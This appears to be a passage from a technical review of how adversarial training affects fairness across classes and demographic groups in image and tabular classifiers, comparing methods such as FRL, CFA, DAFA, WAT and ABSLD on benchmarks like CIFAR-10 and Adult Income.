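Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, worked out when L∞ perturbations help underrepresented subgroups. In their model, each input has a core feature and a spurious one, both with bell-shaped distributions. Whether the perturbations help depends on how often the spurious feature agrees with the label and how easily each feature's two values can be told apart.

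Adversarial training is hard to analyze exactly because the attacks change at every step, so they used a simpler procedure:

1. Train a linear classifier on clean data.
2. Perturb every training input once, in the direction that most harms that classifier.
3. Train a second classifier on the perturbed data.
4. Test both classifiers on clean data in which the spurious feature agrees with the label only half the time, so that the minority counts as much as the majority.

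A small example shows why the outcome varies. Suppose the core feature has a mean of 1 in the direction of the correct label. The spurious feature has a mean of 2, but it points the right way on only 60% of the training inputs, so its average signal is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2, or 0.4. An L∞ perturbation of 0.1 lowers both signals by 0.1. The core feature loses a tenth of its signal and the spurious feature a quarter, so the second classifier relies less on the spurious feature. Other values give other results:

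| Core mean | Spurious mean | How often the spurious feature is right | Core signal lost | Spurious signal lost | Reliance on the spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 60% | 10% | 25% | falls |
| 1 | 2 | 95% | 10% | 6% | rises |
| 2 | 1 | 95% | 5% | 11% | falls |

Wang and colleagues found this pattern across a wide range of values. When the spurious correlation was moderate, L∞ perturbations usually raised accuracy on the balanced test. When it was strong, they raised accuracy if the core feature was easier to separate than the spurious one, and lowered it if the spurious feature was easier. L2 perturbations gave no consistent benefit. Standard adversarial training of a linear classifier produced similar results, so the simpler procedure seems to be a reasonable substitute for it.

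This might explain why the L∞-trained ResNets gave mixed results on backgrounds. But the experiments used only artificial data and linear classifiers, and it is hard to measure how separable "bird" and "lake" are in real photographs. A developer can't yet use the analysis to predict whether adversarial training will help or harm a particular subgroup.

### Face recognition under eyeglass attacks

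In *Sy-FAR*, Najjar, Ronen and Sharif (2025) provide the best evidence that robust networks protect some people less than others. They trained networks to recognize ten celebrities, five men and five women, from about 300 pictures of each. The adversarial training used rectangular patches placed wherever they did the most harm. In the tests, the attacker could change pixels freely, but only inside a pair of eyeglass frames. Someone could print and wear such frames, although these tests altered digital pictures.

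They also made a harder version by replacing two of the women with a pair of sisters who look alike. The table covers both versions and a vision transformer trained on the original ten people. Each figure is an average over ten runs. The last column shows the share of all errors under attack that fell on the most commonly mistaken identity, which would be 10% if errors were evenly spread.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Least protected person | Largest share of errors |
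|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, adversarial training | 96.9% | 58.3% | 2.5% | 31.7% |
| The same, with Sy-FAR | 98.5% | 89.4% | 70.7% | 25.6% |
| Convolutional with sisters, adversarial training | 95.4% | 68.6% | 28.7% | 23.5% |
| The same, with Sy-FAR | 95.5% | 78.2% | 48.9% | 20.1% |
| Transformer, adversarial training | 82.0% | 63.2% | 32.3% | 22.9% |
| The same, with Sy-FAR | 83.9% | 67.8% | 33.7% | 17.1% |

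After plain adversarial training, the convolutional network recognized the average person 58.3% of the time under attack, but the least protected person only 2.5% of the time. The attacker is the one wearing the glasses, so a low figure means that this person can easily evade a surveillance system. In nearly a third of its errors (last column), the network gave the name of one particular person, who may have done nothing at all but runs an unusually high risk of being impersonated.

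Sy-FAR adds a penalty to adversarial training that is essentially the sum of |Cᵢⱼ − Cⱼᵢ| over all pairs of people, where Cᵢⱼ is the average probability that the network assigns to person j for attacked pictures of person i. The penalty pushes the network to mistake Alice for Beth about as often as Beth for Alice. Najjar and colleagues argue that this goal is more realistic than equal protection for everyone, because sisters will always be harder to tell apart than strangers.

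The Sy-FAR paper proves that if errors are symmetric for every pair of people, they are also symmetric between any two groups. The proof adds up the errors across pairs. For example, each rate at which a man is mistaken for a woman is matched by an equal rate in the other direction, so the totals for men and women are equal. Sy-FAR therefore doesn't need gender or ethnicity labels.

But errors can be symmetric and still leave some people less protected than others. Suppose a network mistakes each of two sisters for the other 40% of the time and never makes a mistake about a third person. The errors are symmetric, yet the sisters have a robust accuracy of 60% and the third person has 100%. Symmetry does guarantee that the network mistakes other people for a given person as often as it mistakes that person for someone else. In the experiments, Sy-FAR greatly improved protection for the worst-off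 person in the convolutional networks but raised it by only 1.4 points in the transformer.

The gaps between groups were much smaller than those between individuals. In the version with the sisters, plain adversarial training left an 8-point gap between men and women under attack. Two earlier methods that try to even out protection between classes left gaps of 36 and 32 points in favor of men, and Sy-FAR left a 4-point gap in favor of women. Clean accuracy differed by at most 4 points between groups.

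Each group has only five people, so these figures are weak evidence about men and women in general. If one woman's robust accuracy fell by 40 points, the women's average would fall by 8. The comparisons also include only defended networks, so they can show that gaps remain after adversarial training but not that the training caused them.

### How little of this evidence concerns people

None of the image studies above runs the obvious experiment for demographic groups, which is to train the same network with and without adversarial training and report each group's accuracy on clean and attacked pictures. The networks in *Fairness Through Robustness* were not adversarially trained, Najjar and colleagues had no ordinary network for comparison, and the Waterbirds results are about birds rather than people.

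Much of the research on fairness and robustness is about object classes, so this gap is easy to overlook. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) reviews how efforts to make AI systems robust can make them less fair. The main harm it lists for adversarial training is a larger disparity between classes, which is not evidence about race or gender.

Being easy to attack can be an advantage. Some people alter their own pictures to hide from face recognition, and Najjar and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues in which these alterations worked less well for minority groups. The "attacker" here is someone protecting their privacy, so the groups whose pictures are harder to attack are worse off.

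### Evidence from income records

This comparison is missing for faces but exists for tabular data, where each input is a row of facts about a person. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) used Adult Income, a benchmark of 45,222 records for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The models' inputs excluded sex, and the attacker could change only six numerical fields, such as age and weekly hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations each.

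They measured fairness between men and women in two ways:

- The demographic parity gap is the share of men whom the model labels as high earners minus the share of women.
- The equal opportunity gap makes the same comparison only among people who really are high earners, so it shows whether the model recognizes high-earning men more often than high-earning women.

The table shows averages over three runs, with gaps in percentage points. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on high earners and the accuracy on everyone else.

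| Model and training | Parity gap, clean | Parity gap, attacked | Opportunity gap, clean | Balanced accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, standard | 18.95 | 23.85 | 12.21 | 64.12% |
| Linear, adversarial | 18.48 | 19.18 | 17.32 | 71.88% |
| Linear, adversarial with parity limit | 9.13 | 9.17 | −2.97 | 67.30% |
| Small network, standard | 18.64 | 24.22 | 7.99 | 62.75% |
| Small network, adversarial | 18.30 | 18.89 | 8.74 | 74.20% |
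| Small network, adversarial with parity limit | 10.04 | 9.59 | −8.70 | 71.09% |

Adversarial training hardly changed the parity gap on clean data, which went from 18.95 to 18.48 points in the linear model. But it kept attacks from widening the gap much. An attack widened it by 4.91 points after standard training and by only 0.70 after adversarial training, a reduction of 85.7%. For the small network, the reduction was 89.5%.

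An earlier study of the same records seems to contradict this. According to Rivas and Frank, Sooksatra and Rivas found in 2021 that adversarial training can make a model less fair. But that study used a measure based on equalized odds, which compares groups on how often the model correctly identifies high earners and how often it wrongly labels other people as high earners. The findings may therefore conflict less than they seem to. In the newer study, adversarial training also widened the linear model's opportunity gap on clean data, from 12.2 to 17.3 points. This is weak evidence by itself, because the gap varied by more than four points between runs.

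### Why a parity limit reversed the other gap

Rivas and Frank then trained models with a limit on the parity gap. At a middle setting, the gap fell by about half, and the models still did better under attack than those with standard training. But the opportunity gap reversed, so the models recognized high-earning women more often than high-earning men.

This can happen because the two measures conflict when one group has a larger share of high earners. Suppose 30% of men and 10% of women earn more than $50,000. A perfect model has an opportunity gap of zero but a parity gap of 20 points. A model could achieve parity by labeling 20% of each group as high earners. It would then recognize at most two-thirds of the high-earning men, but it could recognize all the high-earning women. At those rates, the parity gap would be zero and the opportunity gap would be −33 points.

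In the linear model, the limit lowered the share of high-earning men correctly labeled as high earners by 15.75 points and raised the share for women by 4.54 points. This shifted the opportunity gap by about 20.3 points, from 17.32 points in favor of men to about 3 points in favor of women. Most of the improvement in parity came from labeling fewer men as high earners, since the share of all women given that label rose by less than one point.

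At this setting, the linear model's opportunity gap was −2.97 points but varied by 4.4 points between runs, so it isn't a clear reversal. The strictest limit gave much clearer results under attack, with gaps of −19.87 points for the linear model and −22.50 for the small network. It also cut the linear model's balanced accuracy under attack to 58.98%, compared with 64.12% for standard training. The conflict between the measures doesn't depend on adversarial training, so a parity limit could have the same effect on an ordinary model, though Rivas and Frank did not test this.

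A fairness constraint can also make a model easier to attack. *On the Effects of Fairness to Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) studied models that must be equally accurate for every group and found that this constraint can move the decision boundary closer to people's data. The two-class example from the previous section illustrates the increased vulnerability if we treat each class as a group. Standard training put the threshold at −0.34, and robust training moved it up to +0.24. Giving both classes the same clean accuracy, 90.9%, requires moving it down to −0.67. This lowers average accuracy under attack from 74.7% with standard training to 71.4%.

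## Can robust training be made fairer, and at what price?

Robust training can be made fairer, but only partly. Several methods raise the robust accuracy of a network's weakest class, some with little loss in average accuracy, but all of them leave that class far below the average. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, a network trained with TRADES withstood attacks on 48.2% of images overall and 25.9% in its worst class. The method that helped the worst class most raised its figure to 31.0%. Some others achieved smaller gains by sacrificing accuracy on the stronger classes.

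### More weight and larger budgets for weak classes

In the same paper that documented the gap between cats and cars, Xu and colleagues proposed a remedy called Fair Robust Learning (FRL). It minimizes the average robust error but sets two limits for every class i:

clean errorᵢ − average clean error ≤ τ₁

boundary errorᵢ − average boundary error ≤ τ₂

As in TRADES, the boundary error is the share of pictures that the network labels correctly until someone attacks them. Xu and colleagues set both limits at 5 or 7 percentage points. Training starts from a network that is already robust and repeats these steps:

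1. Measure each class's errors on 300 pictures per class held out from training.
2. Adjust the extra weight φᵢ on each class's clean error: φᵢ ← φᵢ + α · (clean errorᵢ − average clean error − τ₁).
3. Adjust the weight on its boundary error in the same way, enlarge the perturbation budget used to attack that class in training, or do both.
4. Train with the new weights and budgets.

For example, the worst class of the PGD-trained network had a clean error of 33.8%, against an average of 15.5%. If the limit is 5 points above the average, this class is 13.3 points over it. If α is 0.05, each round adds about 0.007 to the class's weight, which keeps growing until the class is within the limit.

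Reweighting errors alone did not improve robustness enough. When Xu and colleagues put up to 4.5 times the usual weight on the boundary error for deer, that error fell but the clean error for deer rose. A larger perturbation budget for deer lowered the boundary error without raising the clean error.

With both adjustments, worst-class accuracy under PGD rose from 17.3% to 30.5%, and the average rose from 43.6% to 47.3%. Average clean accuracy fell from 84.5% to 83.0%. However, FRL builds on the TRADES loss, and TRADES with β = 6 reached 50.7% under PGD on average and 22.4% in its worst class. Compared with TRADES, FRL's accuracy under PGD was 8.1 points higher for the worst class and 3.4 points lower on average.

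### Weaker attacks on weak classes

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CFA*, recommend the opposite: a smaller training budget for hard classes. After each pass through the data, their method sets the budget for class k to

εₖ = (λ + tₖ) · ε

where tₖ is the network's robust accuracy on that class's training pictures. If λ is 0.5 and ε is 8/255, a class with 30% robust accuracy gets a budget of 6.4/255 and one with 80% gets 10.4/255. If a budget is too small, the class soon does well in training and its budget grows again. A similar rule gives hard classes a lower β in TRADES, which puts more weight on their clean accuracy.

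Wei and colleagues trained networks with perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. When average robustness was near its peak, budgets above 8/255 helped the easy classes and harmed the hard ones. By the end of training, robust overfitting had set in, and larger budgets helped every class because they reduced it. Wei and colleagues argue that this is why FRL's larger budgets appear to work.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *DAFA*, found that the answer also depends on the training loss. Larger budgets for hard classes raised worst-class accuracy from 21.3% to 23.6% with TRADES but lowered it from 18.3% to 15.2% with plain adversarial training. They suspect that TRADES copes better because it also trains on clean pictures. (They tested with Adaptive Auto Attack, which is not the same as AutoAttack, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those of other papers.)

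The two papers agree that smaller budgets for hard classes help in plain adversarial training. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, they raised worst-class accuracy from 20.1% to 22.8%. With TRADES, larger budgets raised it by 2.3 points in one paper, while smaller budgets raised it by 0.8 points in the other. Worst-class accuracy can vary by about a point between runs, so it is still unclear whether hard classes should get larger or smaller budgets with TRADES.

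Wei and colleagues also found that worst-class accuracy can jump by nearly 10 points from one pass to the next while the average moves by less than one. In one run, average robust accuracy fell from 53.2% after pass 108 to 52.6% after pass 110, while worst-class robust accuracy rose from 23.5% to 28.1%. A developer who keeps the network with the best average could easily end up with a much less fair one. Wei and colleagues' version of weight averaging leaves out any pass after which the worst class scores below 20% on held-out pictures.

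Over five runs, the full CFA method raised worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack from 24.2% to 26.5% and average accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.7% to 50.1%, compared with TRADES with ordinary weight averaging. Clean accuracy fell from 81.2% to 80.4%.

### Shifting protection between similar classes

FRL and CFA account for how hard a class is but not for which other classes it resembles. Lee and colleagues showed that resemblance matters by training two networks on the same cat pictures, one with four other kinds of animal and the other with four kinds of vehicle. Cats were the hardest class for the first network and the easiest for the second.

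They also compared all ten CIFAR-10 classes in a network trained with TRADES. Classes farther from the others, as measured by the network's internal features, had higher robust accuracy. Variation among the pictures within a class made no clear difference to its robust accuracy. This counts against Xu and colleagues' explanation that a class is hard because its pictures vary more.

Their method, DAFA, therefore takes weight mainly from the classes that a weak class is confused with. Let pᵢ(j) be the average probability that the network gives to class j for attacked pictures of class i. A class is harder than another if the network gives it a lower probability on its own pictures. The weight of class i is

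Wᵢ = 1 + λ · (sum of sᵢⱼ over the other classes j)

where sᵢⱼ is pᵢ(j) · pⱼ(j) if class i is the harder of the two, and −pⱼ(i) · pᵢ(i) if it is the easier.

Suppose the network gives the correct class an average probability of 0.30 on attacked cats, 0.45 on dogs and 0.75 on cars. It gives "dog" 0.30 on cats, and it gives "car" 0.02 on both cats and dogs. With λ = 1:

- Cats take 0.30 × 0.45, or 0.135, from dogs and 0.02 × 0.75, or 0.015, from cars. Their weight is 1.15.
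- Dogs lose 0.135 to cats and take 0.015 from cars. Their weight is 0.88.
- Cars lose 0.015 to each of the others. Their weight is 0.97.

In DAFA, dogs give up far more weight than cars, even though cars are the easiest class, because the network mistakes cats for dogs. DAFA then multiplies both the cross-entropy term and the perturbation budget in TRADES by each class's weight. It computes the weights only once, after 70 of 110 passes, so it adds almost no computation.

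In Lee and colleagues' tests, DAFA raised worst-class robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 21.3% to 30.5%. Average robust accuracy fell from 49.8% to 49.1%, and clean accuracy from 82.0% to 81.6%. Most of the gain came from the loss weights, since using them alone raised worst-class accuracy to 28.1%. Increasing λ, which shifts more weight, helped only up to a point. Worst-class accuracy was 32.0% at λ = 1.5 but 29.3% at λ = 2, where clean accuracy fell to 79.8%.

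### Training for the worst class

Another group of methods writes the goal directly into the objective. Li and Liu (2023), in *WAT*, minimize the highest robust loss of any class:

minimize over the network: max over k of (robust loss of class k)

They count the average over all classes as one more "class", so that training can't ignore it. Always training on the current worst class could make the network neglect the others, so WAT gives every class a weight proportional to

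exp( η · sum of the class's past losses on held-out pictures )

If η is 0.1 and the loss on cats exceeds the loss on cars by 1 in each of ten passes, cats end up with about 2.7 times (exactly e times) the weight of cars. Li and Liu prove a bound on the worst class's loss, but it uses each class's lowest loss during training. Those lows can come from different passes, so the bound doesn't guarantee that any single network does well on every class.

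They also tried setting the weight of the worst CIFAR-10 class by hand. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.15 increased worst-class robust accuracy by 23.1% and lowered the average by only 0.09%. Raising it further, to 0.25, lowered both. The large gain makes the approach look better than it is, because the class started at half the equal share of 0.10.

*Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (2023) proposes a similar method, class focused online learning, which can be added to existing adversarial training. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* introduces Class Optimal Distribution Adversarial Training and points out that most of these approaches minimize a weighted sum of the classes' robust losses and differ mainly in how they choose the weights.

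Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning*, limit how uneven the weights can be. Without a limit, the worst possible mix of classes consists entirely of the hardest one, and preparing for that is too pessimistic. Their method, FAAL, adds a third step between the attack and the weight update:

minimize over θ: max over q with KL(uniform ‖ q) ≤ τ of Σ q_c · (robust loss of class c)

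Here q is a mix of classes, and the KL divergence measures how far q is from an equal mix. With τ = 0, this is ordinary adversarial training. With two classes and τ = 0.087, the harder class can get at most 70% of the weight. They report that two passes of fine-tuning make an uneven robust network much fairer without lowering its average clean or robust accuracy.

### Changing which mistakes the network makes

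Sun and colleagues introduced balanced adversarial training (BAT) in 2023. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* that it tries to correct two imbalances. Some classes are easier to attack than others, and models give attacked pictures some wrong labels more often than others. BAT adjusts the strength of the attack for each class so that the training examples lie near the decision boundary.

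FAIR-TAT trains on targeted attacks, which push an image toward a chosen wrong class, so the trainer can decide which confusions to reduce. A method presented at ICLR 2025 tabulates how often the network under attack mistakes each class for each other class. It penalizes the table's spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the table, treated as a matrix, can lengthen a vector. With K classes, the worst class's error rate is at most √K times this norm, so lowering the norm lowers that limit.

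### Sharper labels for weak classes

An ordinary training label gives the correct class a probability of 100%. A soft label gives some of that probability to other classes, which pushes the network less strongly toward the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues started with labels that all gave 20% to the wrong classes, then lowered this share to 5% for hard classes and raised it to 35% for easy ones. Accuracy under PGD on the two hardest CIFAR-10 classes rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%, while average accuracy barely changed, from 52.1% to 52.4%.

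Their full method, Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation (ABSLD), takes its soft labels from a "teacher", a larger network that is already robust. It divides the teacher's class scores by a temperature before turning them into probabilities. Suppose the teacher's scores for a cat picture are 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "car". At a temperature of 1, "cat" gets 67%. At 0.5 it gets 87%, and at 2 it gets 51%. After each pass, ABSLD updates the temperature Tₖ of class k:

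Tₖ ← Tₖ − η · (Rₖ − R̄) / (largest |Rⱼ − R̄| of any class j)

Rₖ is the smaller network's loss on class k, and R̄ is the average loss over all classes. Classes with above-average losses get lower temperatures, which make their labels sharper. ABSLD keeps separate sets of temperatures for clean and attacked pictures.

Using a teacher improves the results considerably. When Zhao and colleagues adjusted soft labels in this way without a teacher, worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 18.0% to 25.7%, while average accuracy fell from 47.2% to 46.1%. With a teacher, worst-class accuracy was 31.0% and average accuracy was 50.3%.

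### How the methods compare

Zhao and colleagues tested many of these methods with the same ResNet-18 design on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack at 8/255. From each training run they kept the network with the highest mean of two scores, average robust accuracy and worst-class robust accuracy. RSLAD, the teacher-based method that ABSLD extends, makes no adjustment for class.

| Training | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Worst-class robust accuracy |
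|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 84.0% | 46.4% | 16.8% |
| TRADES | 81.5% | 48.2% | 25.9% |
| FRL | 82.3% | 46.5% | 28.1% |
| CFA | 78.6% | 50.4% | 26.7% |
| DAFA | 82.1% | 48.1% | 29.0% |
| WAT | 81.1% | 46.0% | 29.5% |
| BAT | 86.7% | 48.2% | 20.7% |
| RSLAD | 82.9% | 51.3% | 25.5% |
| ABSLD | 83.0% | 50.3% | 31.0% |

Switching from plain adversarial training to TRADES raises accuracy on the worst class by 9.1 points, more than any of the fairness methods adds to TRADES. CFA has a high average, but it gains less than a point for the worst class and has the lowest clean accuracy. BAT has the highest clean accuracy, but its worst-class robust accuracy is well below that of TRADES.

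ABSLD leads TRADES on all three measures, but part of that lead comes from the teacher. Compared with RSLAD, which also uses a teacher, ABSLD's accuracy is 5.5 points higher on the worst class and 1.0 point lower on average. Zhao and colleagues also tried changing the class weights in RSLAD instead of the temperatures, but worst-class accuracy was 25.4%, no better than RSLAD's. When they added class weights and class-specific budgets to ABSLD, worst-class accuracy reached 35.0% and average accuracy fell to 49.2%.

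Small differences in the last column mean little. Each class has 1,000 test pictures, so chance can move its accuracy by almost three points either way. The methods also kept their own training schedules. The worst-class accuracy of the baseline, TRADES, varies between papers even with similar networks. It is 25.9% here, 21.7% in the CFA paper and 21.3% in the DAFA paper. DAFA's gain over TRADES is 3.1 points here and 9.2 in its own paper, mostly because TRADES did better here.

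### Do weak classes gain, or do strong ones lose?

A gap between classes can shrink because the weak ones improve or because the strong ones get worse, so a smaller gap is not an improvement in itself. For example, an ordinary network under a strong attack has no gap between classes, since it fails on all of them.

The nine classes that were not the worst under TRADES lost an average of at least 2.8 points of robust accuracy with WAT, 2.1 with FRL and 0.5 with DAFA. These minimums follow from each method's average over all ten classes. For example, WAT's average is 2.2 points below that of TRADES, which is 22 points summed over the classes. The class that was worst under TRADES gained at least 3.6 points, so the other nine lost at least 25.6 between them.

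The losses can be much larger on harder datasets. For CIFAR-100, Zhao and colleagues report average robust accuracy over the ten worst classes, because each class has only 100 test images. Compared with TRADES, WAT raised this average from 3.2% to 3.8%, but it lowered robust accuracy across all classes from 23.6% to 17.5% and clean accuracy from 55.3% to 46.0%.

WAT did no better when Lee and colleagues tested it on STL-10, a dataset of somewhat larger images in ten classes, with only 5,000 for training. Under the same training settings, worst-class robust accuracy was 7.9% with WAT and 7.7% with TRADES. WAT had lower average robust accuracy than TRADES (28.5% against 31.4%) and lower clean accuracy even on the worst class (35.1% against 39.3%).

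In other cases, accuracy on the weak classes rose without lowering the average. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, FRL improved on plain adversarial training on every measure. Under PGD, worst-class accuracy rose from 26.3% to 36.0% and average accuracy from 53.6% to 56.1%, while average clean accuracy rose from 90.6% to 92.3%. On CIFAR-100, CFA also outperformed TRADES, with 4.9% for the ten worst classes, 25.8% average robust accuracy and 59.3% clean accuracy. CFA's weight averaging probably explains part of the improvement.

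Robust training can sometimes be made fairer without sacrificing performance on strong classes, but the gains are small where the problem is worst. On Tiny-ImageNet, ABSLD raised robust accuracy in the worst tenth of classes from 0.9% to 2.3%, which leaves those classes almost unprotected.

### Should the worst class or the average decide?

The argument for judging a model by its worst class is that accuracy on that class is a minimum for any mix of classes. If robust accuracy is at least 30% on every class, it is also at least 30% on any mix of them. A defender can rely on that figure without knowing which classes an attacker will choose.

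The argument for optimizing the average is that it counts every mistake. Under a worst-class objective, a tiny gain in the worst of ten classes would justify large losses in the other nine. Wei and colleagues similarly argue against FRL that lowering overall robustness to help one class could be unfair to the others. More training effort would also achieve little if the hardest class is hard because its pictures are ambiguous.

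Which argument is stronger depends on how often attackers choose the worst class. Suppose the same class is worst before and after, and the other nine share the losses equally. By the figures in the table, WAT prevents more successful attacks than TRADES only if more than about 44% of attacked pictures come from the worst class. The threshold is about 48% for FRL but only 13% for DAFA, not much more than the 10% that an equal mix would give. If attackers always choose the worst class, all three methods do better than TRADES.

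Li and Liu proposed a score that combines both measures. If W and A are the worst-class and average robust accuracy before a change, and W′ and A′ are the figures after it, the score is

ρ = (W′ − W)/W − (A − A′)/A

Compared with TRADES in the table, DAFA scores 0.12 and WAT 0.09, although WAT has slightly higher worst-class accuracy. But the score is misleading when W is close to zero. In Lee and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, DAFA raised worst-class accuracy from 1.33% to 2.33%, or about one more picture in a hundred classified correctly. That adds 0.75 to the score, which would cancel out a fall in average robust accuracy from 25.6% to about 6%.

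### Equal classes and equal people

Nearly all of these tests use CIFAR pictures, house numbers or other collections of everyday objects. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in the FAAL paper that their "robust fairness" may differ from fairness as defined elsewhere in machine learning.

A network that performs equally well on every class can still perform worse for some groups of people. For example, a network trained to tell whether people in portraits wear glasses might do equally well on both classes but worse on darker-skinned faces. FRL, DAFA and WAT would then have almost nothing to correct. The same formulas could use groups instead of classes, but the developer would need to know each person's group.

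In small eyeglass experiments on face recognition by Najjar and colleagues, two methods designed to even out protection between classes left much wider gaps between men and women than plain adversarial training did. Each class in face recognition is a person, so one might have expected these methods to help people directly.
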